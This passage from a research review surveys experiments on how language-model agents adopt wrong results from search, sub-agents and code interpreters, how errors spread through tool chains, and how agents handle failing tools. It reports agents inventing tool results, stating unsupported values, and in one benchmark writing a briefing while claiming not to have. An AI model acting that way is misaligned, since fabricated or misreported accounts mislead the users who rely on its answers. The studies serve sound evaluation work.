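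A second sub-agent test removed the option of leaving the claim out. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts using a sub-agent's reading report, in which the experimenters had changed the one decisive sentence. Adoption of the false claim rose to 94.7%. The override rate was 91.9%, but this is weak evidence of over-reliance. The models got only 40% of these four-choice questions right without the report, so many of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses.

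### How much the models differ

The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives adoption and override rates under the most plausible kind of error for each tool:

| Model | Search: adoption / override | Sub-agent: adoption / override | Code: adoption / override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7 / 66.4 | 38.6 / 21.4 | 37.9 / 34.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 57.7 / 44.1 | 35.5 / 22.7 | 19.2 / 17.0 |
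| Qwen3-30B | 81.9 / 75.2 | 42.2 / 21.5 | 52.2 / 52.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 63.1 / 38.5 | 32.5 / 24.0 | 39.4 / 37.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1 / 21.3 | 36.4 / 23.4 | 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.0 / 30.0 | 45.4 / 30.2 | 23.8 / 20.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0 / 48.6 | 22.5 / 14.1 | 20.4 / 14.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 78.9 / 69.8 | 61.4 / 49.0 | 21.0 / 14.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.0 / 66.0 | 23.9 / 19.1 | 48.8 / 49.1 |
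| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.4 / 76.4 | 40.5 / 31.3 | 60.4 / 60.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.2 / 69.6 | 28.6 / 14.4 | 58.0 / 59.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.4 / 74.9 | 54.9 / 33.0 | 54.6 / 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.4 / 49.5 | 49.0 / 33.8 | 48.4 / 42.8 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 67.7 / 59.1 | 49.9 / 37.3 | 4.9 / 4.7 |

No model resisted wrong results from all three tools. Muse adopted hardly any wrong code output but two-thirds of the wrong search results. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted wrong search results best and wrong code output almost as well as Muse, but it passed on more than a third of the false claims in summaries. The four GPT models could solve between 85% and 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own, but they abandoned about half or more of those correct answers when the interpreter returned a wrong one.

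The low figures for the code interpreter may overstate how well agents resist a wrong result. Yang and colleagues counted every scheduled run for this tool, including any in which the agent skipped the interpreter and did the sum itself. In a separate collection of runs, GPT-OSS-20B did not use the interpreter about a sixth of the time. It isn't clear how often Muse or Gemini 3.7 Flash skipped it.

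The 14 models are mostly small or mid-sized, so the researchers also tried four larger ones on 90 of the search questions:

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models are better than the average of the main group, but all four adopted about half of the wrong answers they saw. The estimates are rough because each model answered each question only once with search and once without. The 95% interval for Sonnet's override rate runs from 14% to 55%. The check covered only search, so it doesn't show whether larger models also accept wrong sums.

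### Facts that change and facts that don't

Since a search is often more up to date than a model's memory, high adoption on fast-changing facts isn't much of a fault. Yang and colleagues' questions came with labels for how quickly the answer changes, which makes it possible to look at unchanging facts separately:

| How fast the answer changes | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 59.7% | 53.9% |
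| Slowly | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Fast | 76.6% | 56.1% |

Adoption is 17 points higher for fast-changing facts than for unchanging ones, but the override rate is nearly the same. Most of the difference must therefore come from questions that the models couldn't answer from memory.

The override rate is still 54% on unchanging facts. This is the best measure of over-reliance in the table, because a right answer about such facts can't have gone out of date. For example, all 14 models first answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey that flew on an American rocket in 1949 and never reached orbit.

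If agents considered whether a fact might be out of date, they would defend their memory of unchanging facts more strongly. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this, with an override rate of 17% on unchanging facts and 34% on fast-changing ones. Both GPT-OSS models did the opposite, as did GPT-5.4-nano, whose rate was 86% on unchanging facts and 66% on fast-changing ones. Perhaps these three models defer to search by default, whether or not a search could add anything.

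Even the 54% overstates how badly agents would do with an ordinary search engine. For every query the agent tried, the editing removed all mentions of the right answer that the software could detect, in up to five results at a time, and left the sites' domains unchanged. The agent therefore saw nothing that contradicted the error, and further searches could only seem to confirm it. Many careful people would also accept the wrong answer about Albert II under those conditions. In real searches, a mistake more often appears beside the correct answer, and the main experiment didn't test whether agents pick the right one in that case.

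### When two results disagree

Other experiments let the agent see the conflict. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should finish one task in each pair, but the other contains a single change that means it should refuse or ask the user first.

In one task, the user wants a briefing based on a slide deck that is supposed to be the approved 2024 draft of privacy legislation. Before writing the briefing, the agent has to check the file's metadata and title slide and confirm the approved version against a registry. The metadata lists the version as 2024, but the registry lists 2025. Checking only the metadata would give an accurate result but wouldn't establish that the deck is the approved version, so the agent should report the mismatch and stop. Some models did that, while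 others stopped without explaining the problem, wrote the briefing anyway, or wrote it but claimed they hadn't.

Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem in the benchmark. On average, the 17 models handled both versions of a pair correctly 28% of the time, ranging from 15% for GPT-5.1 to 40% for Claude Opus 4.7. They mainly failed on the version where the agent should have stopped, where success rates were 43 points lower than on the normal task. Conflicting evidence, failed tools and newly discovered risks are the three kinds of problem in the benchmark that appear only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these, the agent had already received a tool result that contained the reason to stop.

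Visible disagreement between sources therefore doesn't reliably make an agent pause. But Liu and colleagues count an agent as passing only if it stops, so doubting a result isn't enough. An agent that noticed the two dates, chose the registry's and mentioned the discrepancy in its briefing would fail, even though it hadn't been fooled.

### What agents notice in a wrong sum

Arithmetic gives a cleaner test than search because the model can often work out the answer itself and the answer never goes out of date. To corrupt a number, Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided it by a fixed factor, and in half of the problems they also flipped its sign. In one prompt, they asked for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. With a 10% error, the interpreter would return 7.751 or 6.406, or the negative of either. Half of the "plausible" errors were about 10% or less.

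The headline adoption rate of 35.5% is an average of 56.3% when the wrong result kept the correct sign and 14.7% when the sign was flipped. A result with the wrong sign isn't very plausible, so the higher figure is a better guide to what happens when an interpreter's output looks normal. On problems the models could solve alone, they gave up their answer for a same-sign error 50.9% of the time.

Adoption also varied widely with the kind of calculation. It was 13% for addition, 16% for remainders, 37% for division, 43% for multiplication, 48% for powers and 57% for logarithms. The rates roughly rise with how hard each is to do without a calculator. The override rates are almost the same as the adoption rates, so being able to do a calculation gave little protection once the interpreter had returned a different answer.

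When the tool returned a wrong power, seven of the 14 models seem to have checked its sign and little else. Every base in these problems was positive, so a negative answer was impossible. These models adopted between 48% and 50% of the wrong powers, about what they would have adopted by rejecting every negative answer and accepting every positive one. Logarithms can be negative, though none of the correct answers in these problems were, and GPT-OSS-120B adopted every wrong logarithm it was given.

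Running the same code again wouldn't have exposed the fault, because the factor stayed fixed for each problem. An agent could easily have exposed it by asking the interpreter to print the number 2, since the output would have been something like 2.2.

The agents did better on longer word problems. Seven models worked on 871 of these with an interpreter whose errors kept the right sign, and they adopted the wrong number in 21.5% of the runs where they used the interpreter. The rate was 1.7% for Gemma-4-12B and 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Tests that use bare arithmetic may therefore overstate how readily agents accept wrong code output in more natural tasks.

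### The same number from a user

As described earlier, six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers that came from the interpreter but only 1.8% of those that came from the user. On problems the models could solve alone, the override rate was 39.4% when the wrong number came from the interpreter and 0.2% when it came from the user. GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate was 60% for the interpreter's wrong numbers and 1% for the user's.

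When the user gave a correct number, the models got about 97% of the problems right, compared with about 86% when they had no number, so they weren't simply ignoring the user. They seem to have used the good numbers and rejected nearly all the bad ones. This is very close to good trust calibration, but the same models performed badly when the same numbers came from a tool.

The instructions may explain much of the difference. The prompt for an agent with the interpreter included "Use the tool to solve the problem," while the prompt for working without a tool said "Solve the problem yourself." In the search part of this comparison, Yang and colleagues used the no-tool prompt when the information came from the user. If they did the same for arithmetic, the models had opposite instructions about whether to do the sum themselves, and the 40.2% partly measures obedience to the prompt. A fairer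 test would give the agent an interpreter and leave it free to ignore the output.

Search had no such instruction, and the source of a wrong answer made little difference there on average. Gemma-4-31B adopted wrong answers more often when they came from a user (84%) than when they came from its own searches (66%). So agents do not consistently trust tools over people.

### A tool that makes its own mistakes

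Errors that researchers plant may be harder to catch than real ones. Wang and Vemuri didn't need to plant any in their study of agents that sort scientific papers by subject, because the agents' tool, a graph neural network, was often wrong on its own.

The 7-billion-parameter agent agreed with the network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. These figures include papers on which the network was right, but they also let us calculate the minimum share of its mistakes that the agent copied. The network did best on papers whose neighbours mostly shared their category. It was wrong on 29% of those papers, and the agent disagreed with it on 0.8% of them. Even if every disagreement fell on a wrong answer, the agent copied about 97% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation gives at least 95% in the other groups. By comparison, the highest adoption rate for any model and tool in the table of planted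 errors is 83%.

To estimate how much accuracy the agent lost through deference, Wang and Vemuri compared it with an ideal chooser, which gets a paper right whenever this agent, the neighbour look-up agent or the model alone does. The ideal chooser scored 12, 18 and 22 percentage points higher in the three groups of papers. It chooses with hindsight, so these figures are upper limits on what better judgement could gain from these options.

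Results were similar on a second dataset, of Wikipedia articles on computer science. Agreement with the network was 96% to 100%, and the ideal chooser scored 3 to 23 points higher.

The experiment has two important limits, which are that its main results come from small, old Qwen2.5 models and that its prompt encouraged tool use. When given an English version of the prompt, two other models of the same size called the network readily but agreed with it much less often, Mistral-7B on 53% of papers and OLMo-2-7B on 60%. Qwen still agreed on 98% with the English prompt, so the change from Chinese doesn't explain the difference. Near-total deference therefore seems to be partly specific to Qwen models. Disagreeing with the network didn't help the other two models, which got 32% and 36% of the papers right, while the network alone got 49%.

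### Whether larger models trust tools less

The title of Wang and Vemuri's paper claims that stronger models defer more. On average, Qwen2.5 agents agreed with the network 60% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. The half-billion-parameter model barely managed to call the tool.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger models usually adopted fewer plausible errors than smaller versions of the same model. Their table of 14 models includes five such pairs: the two Qwen3 sizes with thinking, the same two without it, the two Gemmas, GPT-5.4-mini and nano, and the two GPT-OSS models. Across three tools that makes 15 comparisons, and the larger model adopted fewer errors in 13 of them. The exceptions are Qwen3 with thinking on summaries and GPT-OSS on code. Sun and colleagues also found that their smaller models were the ones that trusted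 the calculator too much.

The two findings can be reconciled. The smallest model in the 14-model study, at 12 billion parameters, is larger than any that Wang and Vemuri tried. Nearly all of the rise in agreement they found came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the 1.5-billion model, as noted earlier, lost accuracy by departing from the network. Probably a model first becomes competent enough to use a tool's answer properly, which raises agreement, and then gains more knowledge as it grows further, which helps it recognise mistakes. This remains a guess, because nobody has yet tested one family of models on one task across the whole range.

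Wang and Vemuri's stronger point is that as an agent's own model improves, an agent that keeps copying its tool can fall further short of the accuracy it could reach, even if it defers at the same rate. For papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, the ideal chooser's lead over the agent grew from 12 points at 3 billion parameters to 22 at 7 billion, in all five repetitions of the experiment. The agent's accuracy hardly changed, because it was copying the same network, while the alternatives improved with the larger model. The gap didn't change significantly in the other two groups.

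A model's size is a poor predictor of how often it will adopt wrong results. Qwen3-30B with thinking turned on adopted fewer wrong search results and false summaries than the 235-billion-parameter version with thinking turned off. Among three models with about 30 billion parameters, Muse adopted 5% of the wrong code results, Gemma 20%, and Qwen3 without thinking 52%.

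## Experiments that corrupt a result inside a longer task

In the chair example, the agent looked up the exchange rate only once. A longer task can give an agent more chances to catch a mistake. It may search again, read a page that contradicts an earlier one, or arrive at a total that makes no sense. To measure how much these chances help, researchers corrupt a result partway through a task and let the agent carry on. In these experiments, a single wrong result often does less damage than the single-call tests might suggest, if later results are correct and concern the same fact.

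### One wrong result among honest ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests this most directly. The researchers began with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They replaced one search result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue from there with a working search tool. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of replacement.

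The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs the researchers judged. The choice of model mattered more than anything else the study varied. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%.

In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent recovered silently, getting the right answer without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. It got the right answer and acknowledged the problem in about 33% of runs, and got the wrong answer in the other 12.5%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when it was fluent but wrong.

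An agent can recover without noticing an error if it finds the right fact in a later search and uses that instead. It can also recover if its model learned the answer in training. The models have probably seen many of HotpotQA's answers, because the dataset came out in 2018 and its answers are on Wikipedia. A model that could have answered without the result didn't depend on it. The 87.5% therefore probably overstates how well agents would recover from a wrong customer balance or exchange rate, which no model would have learned in training.

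When an agent recovers from a bad result without mentioning it, the user also isn't warned that the source is bad. An agent that hasn't noticed the problem has no reason to avoid the same source in the next task.

*AgentCheck*, a testing tool for developers, similarly records an agent's run, then repeats it with an altered tool response. Once the agent's behaviour diverges from the recording, later calls go to the real tools. In tests of five agents on 120 scenarios covering 12 kinds of fault, the best agent passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. The failures were usually silent, with the agent confidently using an incorrect output.

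Recovery can also use many more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In a case study of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that disturbances raised the average number of tokens used in a successful run by 73%. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs account for most of the increase. These disturbances included misleading tool descriptions as well as bad information, so the figure isn't specific to wrong results. Still, counting only successes can hide much of the harm.

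### When the evidence stays wrong

The outcome is different when every later search is bad too. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent up to eight steps to search, look something up on a page, or answer. They kept the prompt, tools and model settings the same and changed only what the tools returned. In one condition, the agent received proper evidence. In another, it received none and had to rely on its memory. In a third, "shuffled" condition, every search returned a paragraph from the wrong page.

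The table shows the results, along with those of a small trial in which a calculator returned numbers that were off by about 10%. The HotpotQA scores are F1 scores, which here measure how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, with 100 as a perfect match. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. In FEVER, the agent judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

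| Task | Model | Correct results | No evidence | Persistently wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K with calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

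In every row, the agent did worse with a bad tool than with no evidence. The usual comparison between a working tool and a broken one shows only that the broken tool is less useful. GPT-4o scored 52.7 from memory, so it knew many of the answers, but its score fell to almost zero when it was given bad search results.

A better search engine didn't remove the effect. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a search tool that, in the correct condition, always found the necessary pages. Its score in that condition rose from 44.8 to 54.9, but its score with shuffled results stayed at 4.8. When asked to write a plan first, Qwen2.5-7B still scored lower with wrong evidence (0.2) than with no evidence (16.5).

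Llama's HotpotQA scores are not very informative, because the model gets only 2.9 without evidence and can hardly score lower. All four models date from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on only 100 questions. Still, the stronger model was not much better protected than the weaker ones, which is some evidence that knowledge alone doesn't solve the problem.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

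A score near zero can mean that the agent gave a wrong answer or that it gave none. The difference matters a lot to the user, who can look elsewhere if the agent gives no answer but may act on a false one. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of their low scores are of each kind, but some of their other figures offer clues.

With shuffled results, GPT-4o took an average of 7.81 steps out of a maximum of eight. Over 100 questions, that is 19 steps short of the maximum, so at least 81 runs reached the eighth step. Some of those may have ended with an answer on that step, but most of GPT-4o's failures look like long, fruitless searches. The model seems to have kept looking for a page that would settle the question when it would have done better to stop and answer from memory.

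The FEVER scores suggest something similar. An agent that guessed at random would be right far more often than 11% or 3% of the time, so an agent that scores this low must be wrong in a systematic way. For example, it might often conclude that there isn't enough information, or never reach a verdict. "Not enough information" is a sensible conclusion when every page is about something else, even if the scoring counts it as an error.

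The calculator trial is better evidence of misplaced trust. A word problem calls for a number, and the agent had a believable one, so most of the drop from 52% to 14% is probably wrong answers. The 50-point drop in GPT-4o's search score and the 38-point drop here may therefore be quite different failures. Both are over-reliance only in the broad sense that the agent would have done better without its tool.

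### One bad search or many

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when good evidence returns. Each HotpotQA question comes with a packet of Wikipedia pages, some of which contain the answer while others are distractors on related topics. In one condition, they limited every search to the distractors. In another, only the first search returned a distractor and the tool worked properly afterwards. These are Qwen2.5-7B's scores:

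| What the searches returned | F1 |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence throughout | 44.8 |
| A distractor first, then correct evidence | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Distractors throughout | 9.5 |
| Shuffled paragraphs throughout | 4.7 |

One distractor lowered the agent's score by 5.7 points, while a steady supply of them lowered it by 35.3. The smaller drop agrees well with the high recovery rate in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, where later searches also returned uncorrupted results. An agent that used a bad search tool once and a good one afterwards still scored much higher than an agent with no evidence.

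Zhang and colleagues then compared how two models fail when either the first search result or every result is corrupted. For Qwen2.5-7B, corrupting only the first result caused much of the damage that corrupting all of them did. GPT-4o tolerated one bad result fairly well but collapsed when every result was bad. Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern "concentrated anchoring" and the second "distributed trust collapse", and they stress that these names describe what happened without identifying a mechanism.

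A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4o has more factual knowledge. A wrong name in the first result can misdirect every later search, as in the earlier example of the wrong company, even if the tool returns correct results again. When answering without evidence, GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Qwen2.5-7B, so it could more often recognise that a page was irrelevant or supply the right name itself. That knowledge helps an agent make a better second search, but it is much less useful if every result is wrong.

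The evidence that Qwen is so easily misled by a first result is mixed, however. When only the first search returned a distractor, which also corrupts just one result, the damage was only 16% of what distractors caused when they appeared throughout. The two findings may differ because the replacement text differed, or because the comparison with GPT-4o counted each run only as a success or a failure. One misleading page on a related topic usually did not make Qwen2.5-7B fail.

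Zhang and colleagues found further support for this when they trained a simple statistical model to predict failure from the agent's first step, using features such as the overlap between the question and the title of the page the agent found. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictor's AUROC was 0.80 on a mixture of correct, distractor and shuffled runs. On runs that began badly and then received correct evidence, the same predictor's AUROC fell to 0.52, about as good as guessing. In the first set of runs, a bad first result meant that all the later ones would be bad too, and this is probably much of what the predictor had learned.

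They also found that more hedging and longer reasoning in the first step went with later failure. An agent can write doubtful sentences about a result and still base its next search on it, so a cautious tone isn't a sign that the agent will recover. (Some simple attempts to repair these failures had only limited success.)

### Two tools, both wrong

In many practical tasks, an agent passes a result from one tool to another. Yang and colleagues tested six models on 54 tasks in which the agent had to find a fact, either by web search or by asking a second language model, and then use it in a calculation in a code interpreter. With correct results from both tools, the agents got 98.4% to 98.8% of the tasks right on average, depending on the combination of tools. When both results contained plausible errors, accuracy fell to between 19.8% and 26.2%.

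This is like giving the agent in the chair example a wrong exchange rate and then a faulty multiplication as well. These are the average adoption and override rates for each tool:

| Combination | Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and code interpreter | Search | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| Search and code interpreter | Code interpreter | 55.0% | 52.2% |
| Sub-agent and code interpreter | Sub-agent | 62.6% | 65.6% |
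| Sub-agent and code interpreter | Code interpreter | 52.7% | 51.0% |

The agents resisted each error about half the time, but they had to resist both to answer correctly. If resisting one error were independent of resisting the other, agents would avoid both in 23% of the search tasks (0.509 × 0.450) and 18% of the sub-agent tasks, which is close to the observed accuracy. Ordinary rates of over-reliance at two successive steps are therefore enough to explain the low scores, without any special weakness in longer tasks. The close match also suggests that receiving a strange fact didn't make agents much more suspicious of the calculation that followed.

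In a separate test on questions that need several searches, the agents adopted the planted answer 58.9% of the time, and the override rate was 47.3%. Both rates are lower than the 68.0% and 56.4% for simpler search questions, though the questions also differ in other ways. In all these tests, the corruption was persistent and the agent had no uncorrupted tool it could have used to detect it.

### An accurate result for the wrong question

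A tool can return a correct result that still misleads the agent. If the agent asks for the weather in London but the call goes out for Manchester, the service will accurately report Manchester's temperature. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, deliberately caused this kind of error. Seven models did the same simulated weather, calendar and medical tasks twice, once normally and once with one argument of the first tool call changed after the model wrote it and before the tool ran. The new argument might be another city, another patient's number or a date 180 days off. The altered call was still validly formed, so it usually caused no error message, and the agent could catch the mistake only by noticing that the result was wrong for the request.

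Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points with a 95% interval of 18.4 to 25.5. Of the 516 tasks that the agents solved without interference, they failed 286, or 55%, when a single argument was wrong. (A few of these failures are ordinary variation, since 47 pairs went the other way.)

Two of the seven models pulled this average down because they often ran no tools, so the wrong arguments could do no harm. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and GPT-4o-mini often made malformed calls or none. A model that makes up its answers without using the tools can therefore appear robust to errors on this kind of test. The other five models showed increases of 25 to 36 points.

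In 376 pairs, the altered run made at least one call and none of its calls failed the tool's checks. In these pairs, the error rate rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%, and the agents lost two-thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved. Which pairs are included depends on what happened in the altered runs, so the increase is not a clean causal estimate. But it is probably the better guide to what an unnoticed wrong argument does in a system that works as intended.

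Unlike the search experiments, this one shows how the spoiled runs ended. In 157 of the 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and in 135 of those its answer also reported values that the correct result didn't support. In another 27, the agent invented a result, so at least 162 of the spoiled runs (57%) ended in an unsupported claim. The agent refused in 39 runs, and in most of the rest it left out a required call.

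Gurram measured this with a program that recomputes the correct tool result and checks the agent's calls and reported values against it. Earlier versions of the work used a panel of three language models as judges. The judges' only reference answer was a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they couldn't tell whether a temperature was right. The panel's verdicts showed errors increasing by 2.5 points on the same 1,085 pairs. A cruder method, which checked the answer for words from the reference, made the wrong argument appear to reduce errors by 3.2 points.

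The first version of the paper, *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026), estimated that a wrong argument led to a wrong answer with a probability of about 0.62. Gurram has since withdrawn this figure. The old method divided each run into stages and measured how often an error that had affected the run went on to make the answer wrong. But it counted an error as having affected the run only if a tool had reported a problem or the word-matching method had already marked the answer wrong, so the outcome partly determined which runs were used to measure it. It also included many runs in which the agent's own malformed call had failed, and in most of these the altered value never reached the tool. The old estimate is therefore unreliable, even though the new figures of 55% and two-thirds fall on either side of it.

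The software that ran these agents makes the exact numbers hard to generalise. It didn't show the models what arguments each tool expected, which caused many malformed calls. It also ended a run as soon as a model wrote a final answer, even if the same message contained a tool call that hadn't run yet.

### How an agent's own mistakes add up

An agent can also introduce an error itself by choosing the wrong tool or sending a wrong argument early in a chain of calls. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured this with chains of up to eight calls. At each step, the agent held a number and had to choose one tool if the number was even and another if it was odd. The tool then turned that number into a new one.

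They scored each model in two ways. In one, they supplied a correct history before every step, so the score measures only how well the model handles the next call. In the other, the model worked from its own history, mistakes included. If $p$ is the share of correct calls with a correct history and $g$ is the share with the model's own history, the loss from earlier mistakes is

$$L = 1 - \frac{g}{p}$$

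These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Calls in the chain | Correct calls, correct history | Correct calls, own history | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 2 | 69% | 59% | 15% |
| 4 | 60% | 37% | 39% |
| 6 | 57% | 18% | 69% |
| 8 | 54% | 17% | 68% |

The first column of scores falls slowly, so longer histories made the task a bit harder even when they were correct. The second falls much faster because each mistake spoils the calls after it. A second small model, allam-2-7b, also lost 68% in chains of six, but it applied the odd-even rule worse than chance. It was hardly doing the task, so Llama-3.1-8B is the more informative case. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the larger models, made no mistakes in 298 steps working from its own history, so these tasks are too easy to show how errors spread in a model like this.

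The size of the loss also depends on how one scores a call. Suppose one tool computes 7*x* + 3 and the other 9*x* + 5, both keeping only the last two digits, and the agent never sees these formulas. It should use the first tool for even numbers and the second for odd ones. It starts with 12, so it should use the first tool and get 87, but it mistakenly uses the second and gets 13. Both 87 and 13 are odd, so the agent is right to use the second tool next, and it sends that tool 13. But the input in the answer key is 87, so this call counts as wrong.

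The same thing will happen at every later step. The agent can follow the rule perfectly from then on and still never match the key, because it cannot work out the numbers it would have received. In the actual experiment, an agent had about a 1 in 100,000 chance at each step of returning to the correct path by luck. Noorain and colleagues found that none of the 869 calls made after a mistake matched the key. An agent that often tried to correct itself would have produced the same result, so this finding does not prove that agents never recover.

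With this kind of scoring, a call can be right only if all the calls before it were right. Writing $p_t$ for the chance of a correct call at step $t$ with a correct history, and $g_t$ for the same chance with the agent's own history,

$$g_t = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_t$$

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step would therefore show a loss of 23% at the sixth step ($1 - 0.95^5$), however well it copes after a mistake. This loss matters to a user who wanted the correct final number, but it doesn't measure the agent's ability to recover.

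Noorain and colleagues rescored the same runs, counting a call as correct if it was right for the number the agent had at that point. After an earlier mistake, Llama-3.1-8B was 15% less likely to make a correct call and allam-2-7b was 32% less likely. The 89% intervals are wide (2% to 27% and 7% to 50%), but both exclude zero. So a mistake did make the models somewhat worse at the next step, but most of the apparent collapse came from calls that were correct for a wrong number. A weakness of this scoring is that an agent could score very well without ever finishing the user's task.

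Gurram's old judges had the opposite problem. They accepted or rejected answers without access to the correct value, so they missed most of the damage from a wrong argument. Matching against a fixed path catches all of the damage but cannot detect recovery. A figure for how far errors spread is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of scoring produced it.

### What decides whether an error survives

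**Dependence on the result** is the first term in the propagation formula given earlier. Most of these experiments assume dependence by corrupting an important result, so they can't show how often it holds in ordinary tasks. Noorain and colleagues give an example of its effect. In chains of four calls, Llama-3.3-70B made six of its seven errors on the last step, where they could not affect a later one, so it appeared immune to its own mistakes. In chains of six calls it lost 19%.

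**Plausibility.** Believable errors are harder to notice, but they aren't always the most damaging over a longer task. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, agents often spotted irrelevant evidence and rarely spotted fluent errors, yet each model's recovery rate varied little across error types. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, shuffled paragraphs did slightly more harm than distractors on related topics. An absurd result is less likely to end up in the answer, but it still leaves the agent without the fact it needed. Plausibility probably has more influence on whether a failing agent gives a false answer or no answer than on whether it fails at all.

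**Persistence** has the best support of these conditions, because Zhang and colleagues varied it while keeping the model, the questions and the kind of wrong page the same. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 with one wrong page and 9.5 with wrong pages throughout. The comparison covers only one small model and one set of questions, though GPT-4o's results are consistent with it.

After a wrong result, an agent can recover only if it checks the fact again with a tool that works, or already knows enough to do without one. This may explain why recovery rates differ so much between studies. After one bad search result on HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 got the wrong answer in only 2% to 6% of cases. In Gurram's experiment, one wrong argument made the smaller GPT-4.1-mini fail about 48% of the tasks it had otherwise solved. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the agents also had different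 chances to recover. A HotpotQA agent could search again and might well remember the answer. Gurram's weather values were randomly generated and the patients were fictitious, so the agent could learn the right value only by repeating the call with the right argument. It had no reason to do that if it hadn't noticed anything wrong.

The exchange rate in the chair example is closer to Gurram's case, since no later call could have exposed it.

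## Experiments with tools that fail or return partial data

In the experiments described so far, the tools seemed to work but returned wrong content. Tools can also fail to open a file, take too long to answer, or return only some of a query's rows. An agent that can't get the right answer can still handle the failure well by telling the user that the data is unavailable. Studies of broken tools therefore need to count an agent's admission that it couldn't answer separately from a false answer.

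### Breaking real tools

For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built RetryRealistic, a test environment with mostly real components. The agent works with actual files, SQLite databases, a small local web server and a shell that accepts 24 commands. When a fault makes a file unreadable, the operating system itself blocks the agent from opening it. The 30 tasks require a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task.

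A fault occurs the first time the agent makes a particular call. Three of the nine faults, such as a locked database, are temporary and clear up half the time when the agent tries again. The other six are permanent, so the agent has to find the data some other way or report that it couldn't.

Four agents attempted each task three times under every fault that could apply to it, which gave 2,100 runs with a fault. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known correct one. Answers with wrong or unsupported values counted as fabrications, and reports that the data was unavailable counted as honest failures.

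| Model | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek and Haiku recovered about equally often, but when they didn't get the right answer, Haiku gave a false one about half the time, compared with about one time in six for DeepSeek. The label "honest failure" is slightly generous, since it also covers runs in which the agent never gave an answer.

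The results also varied a lot by fault:

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
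| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

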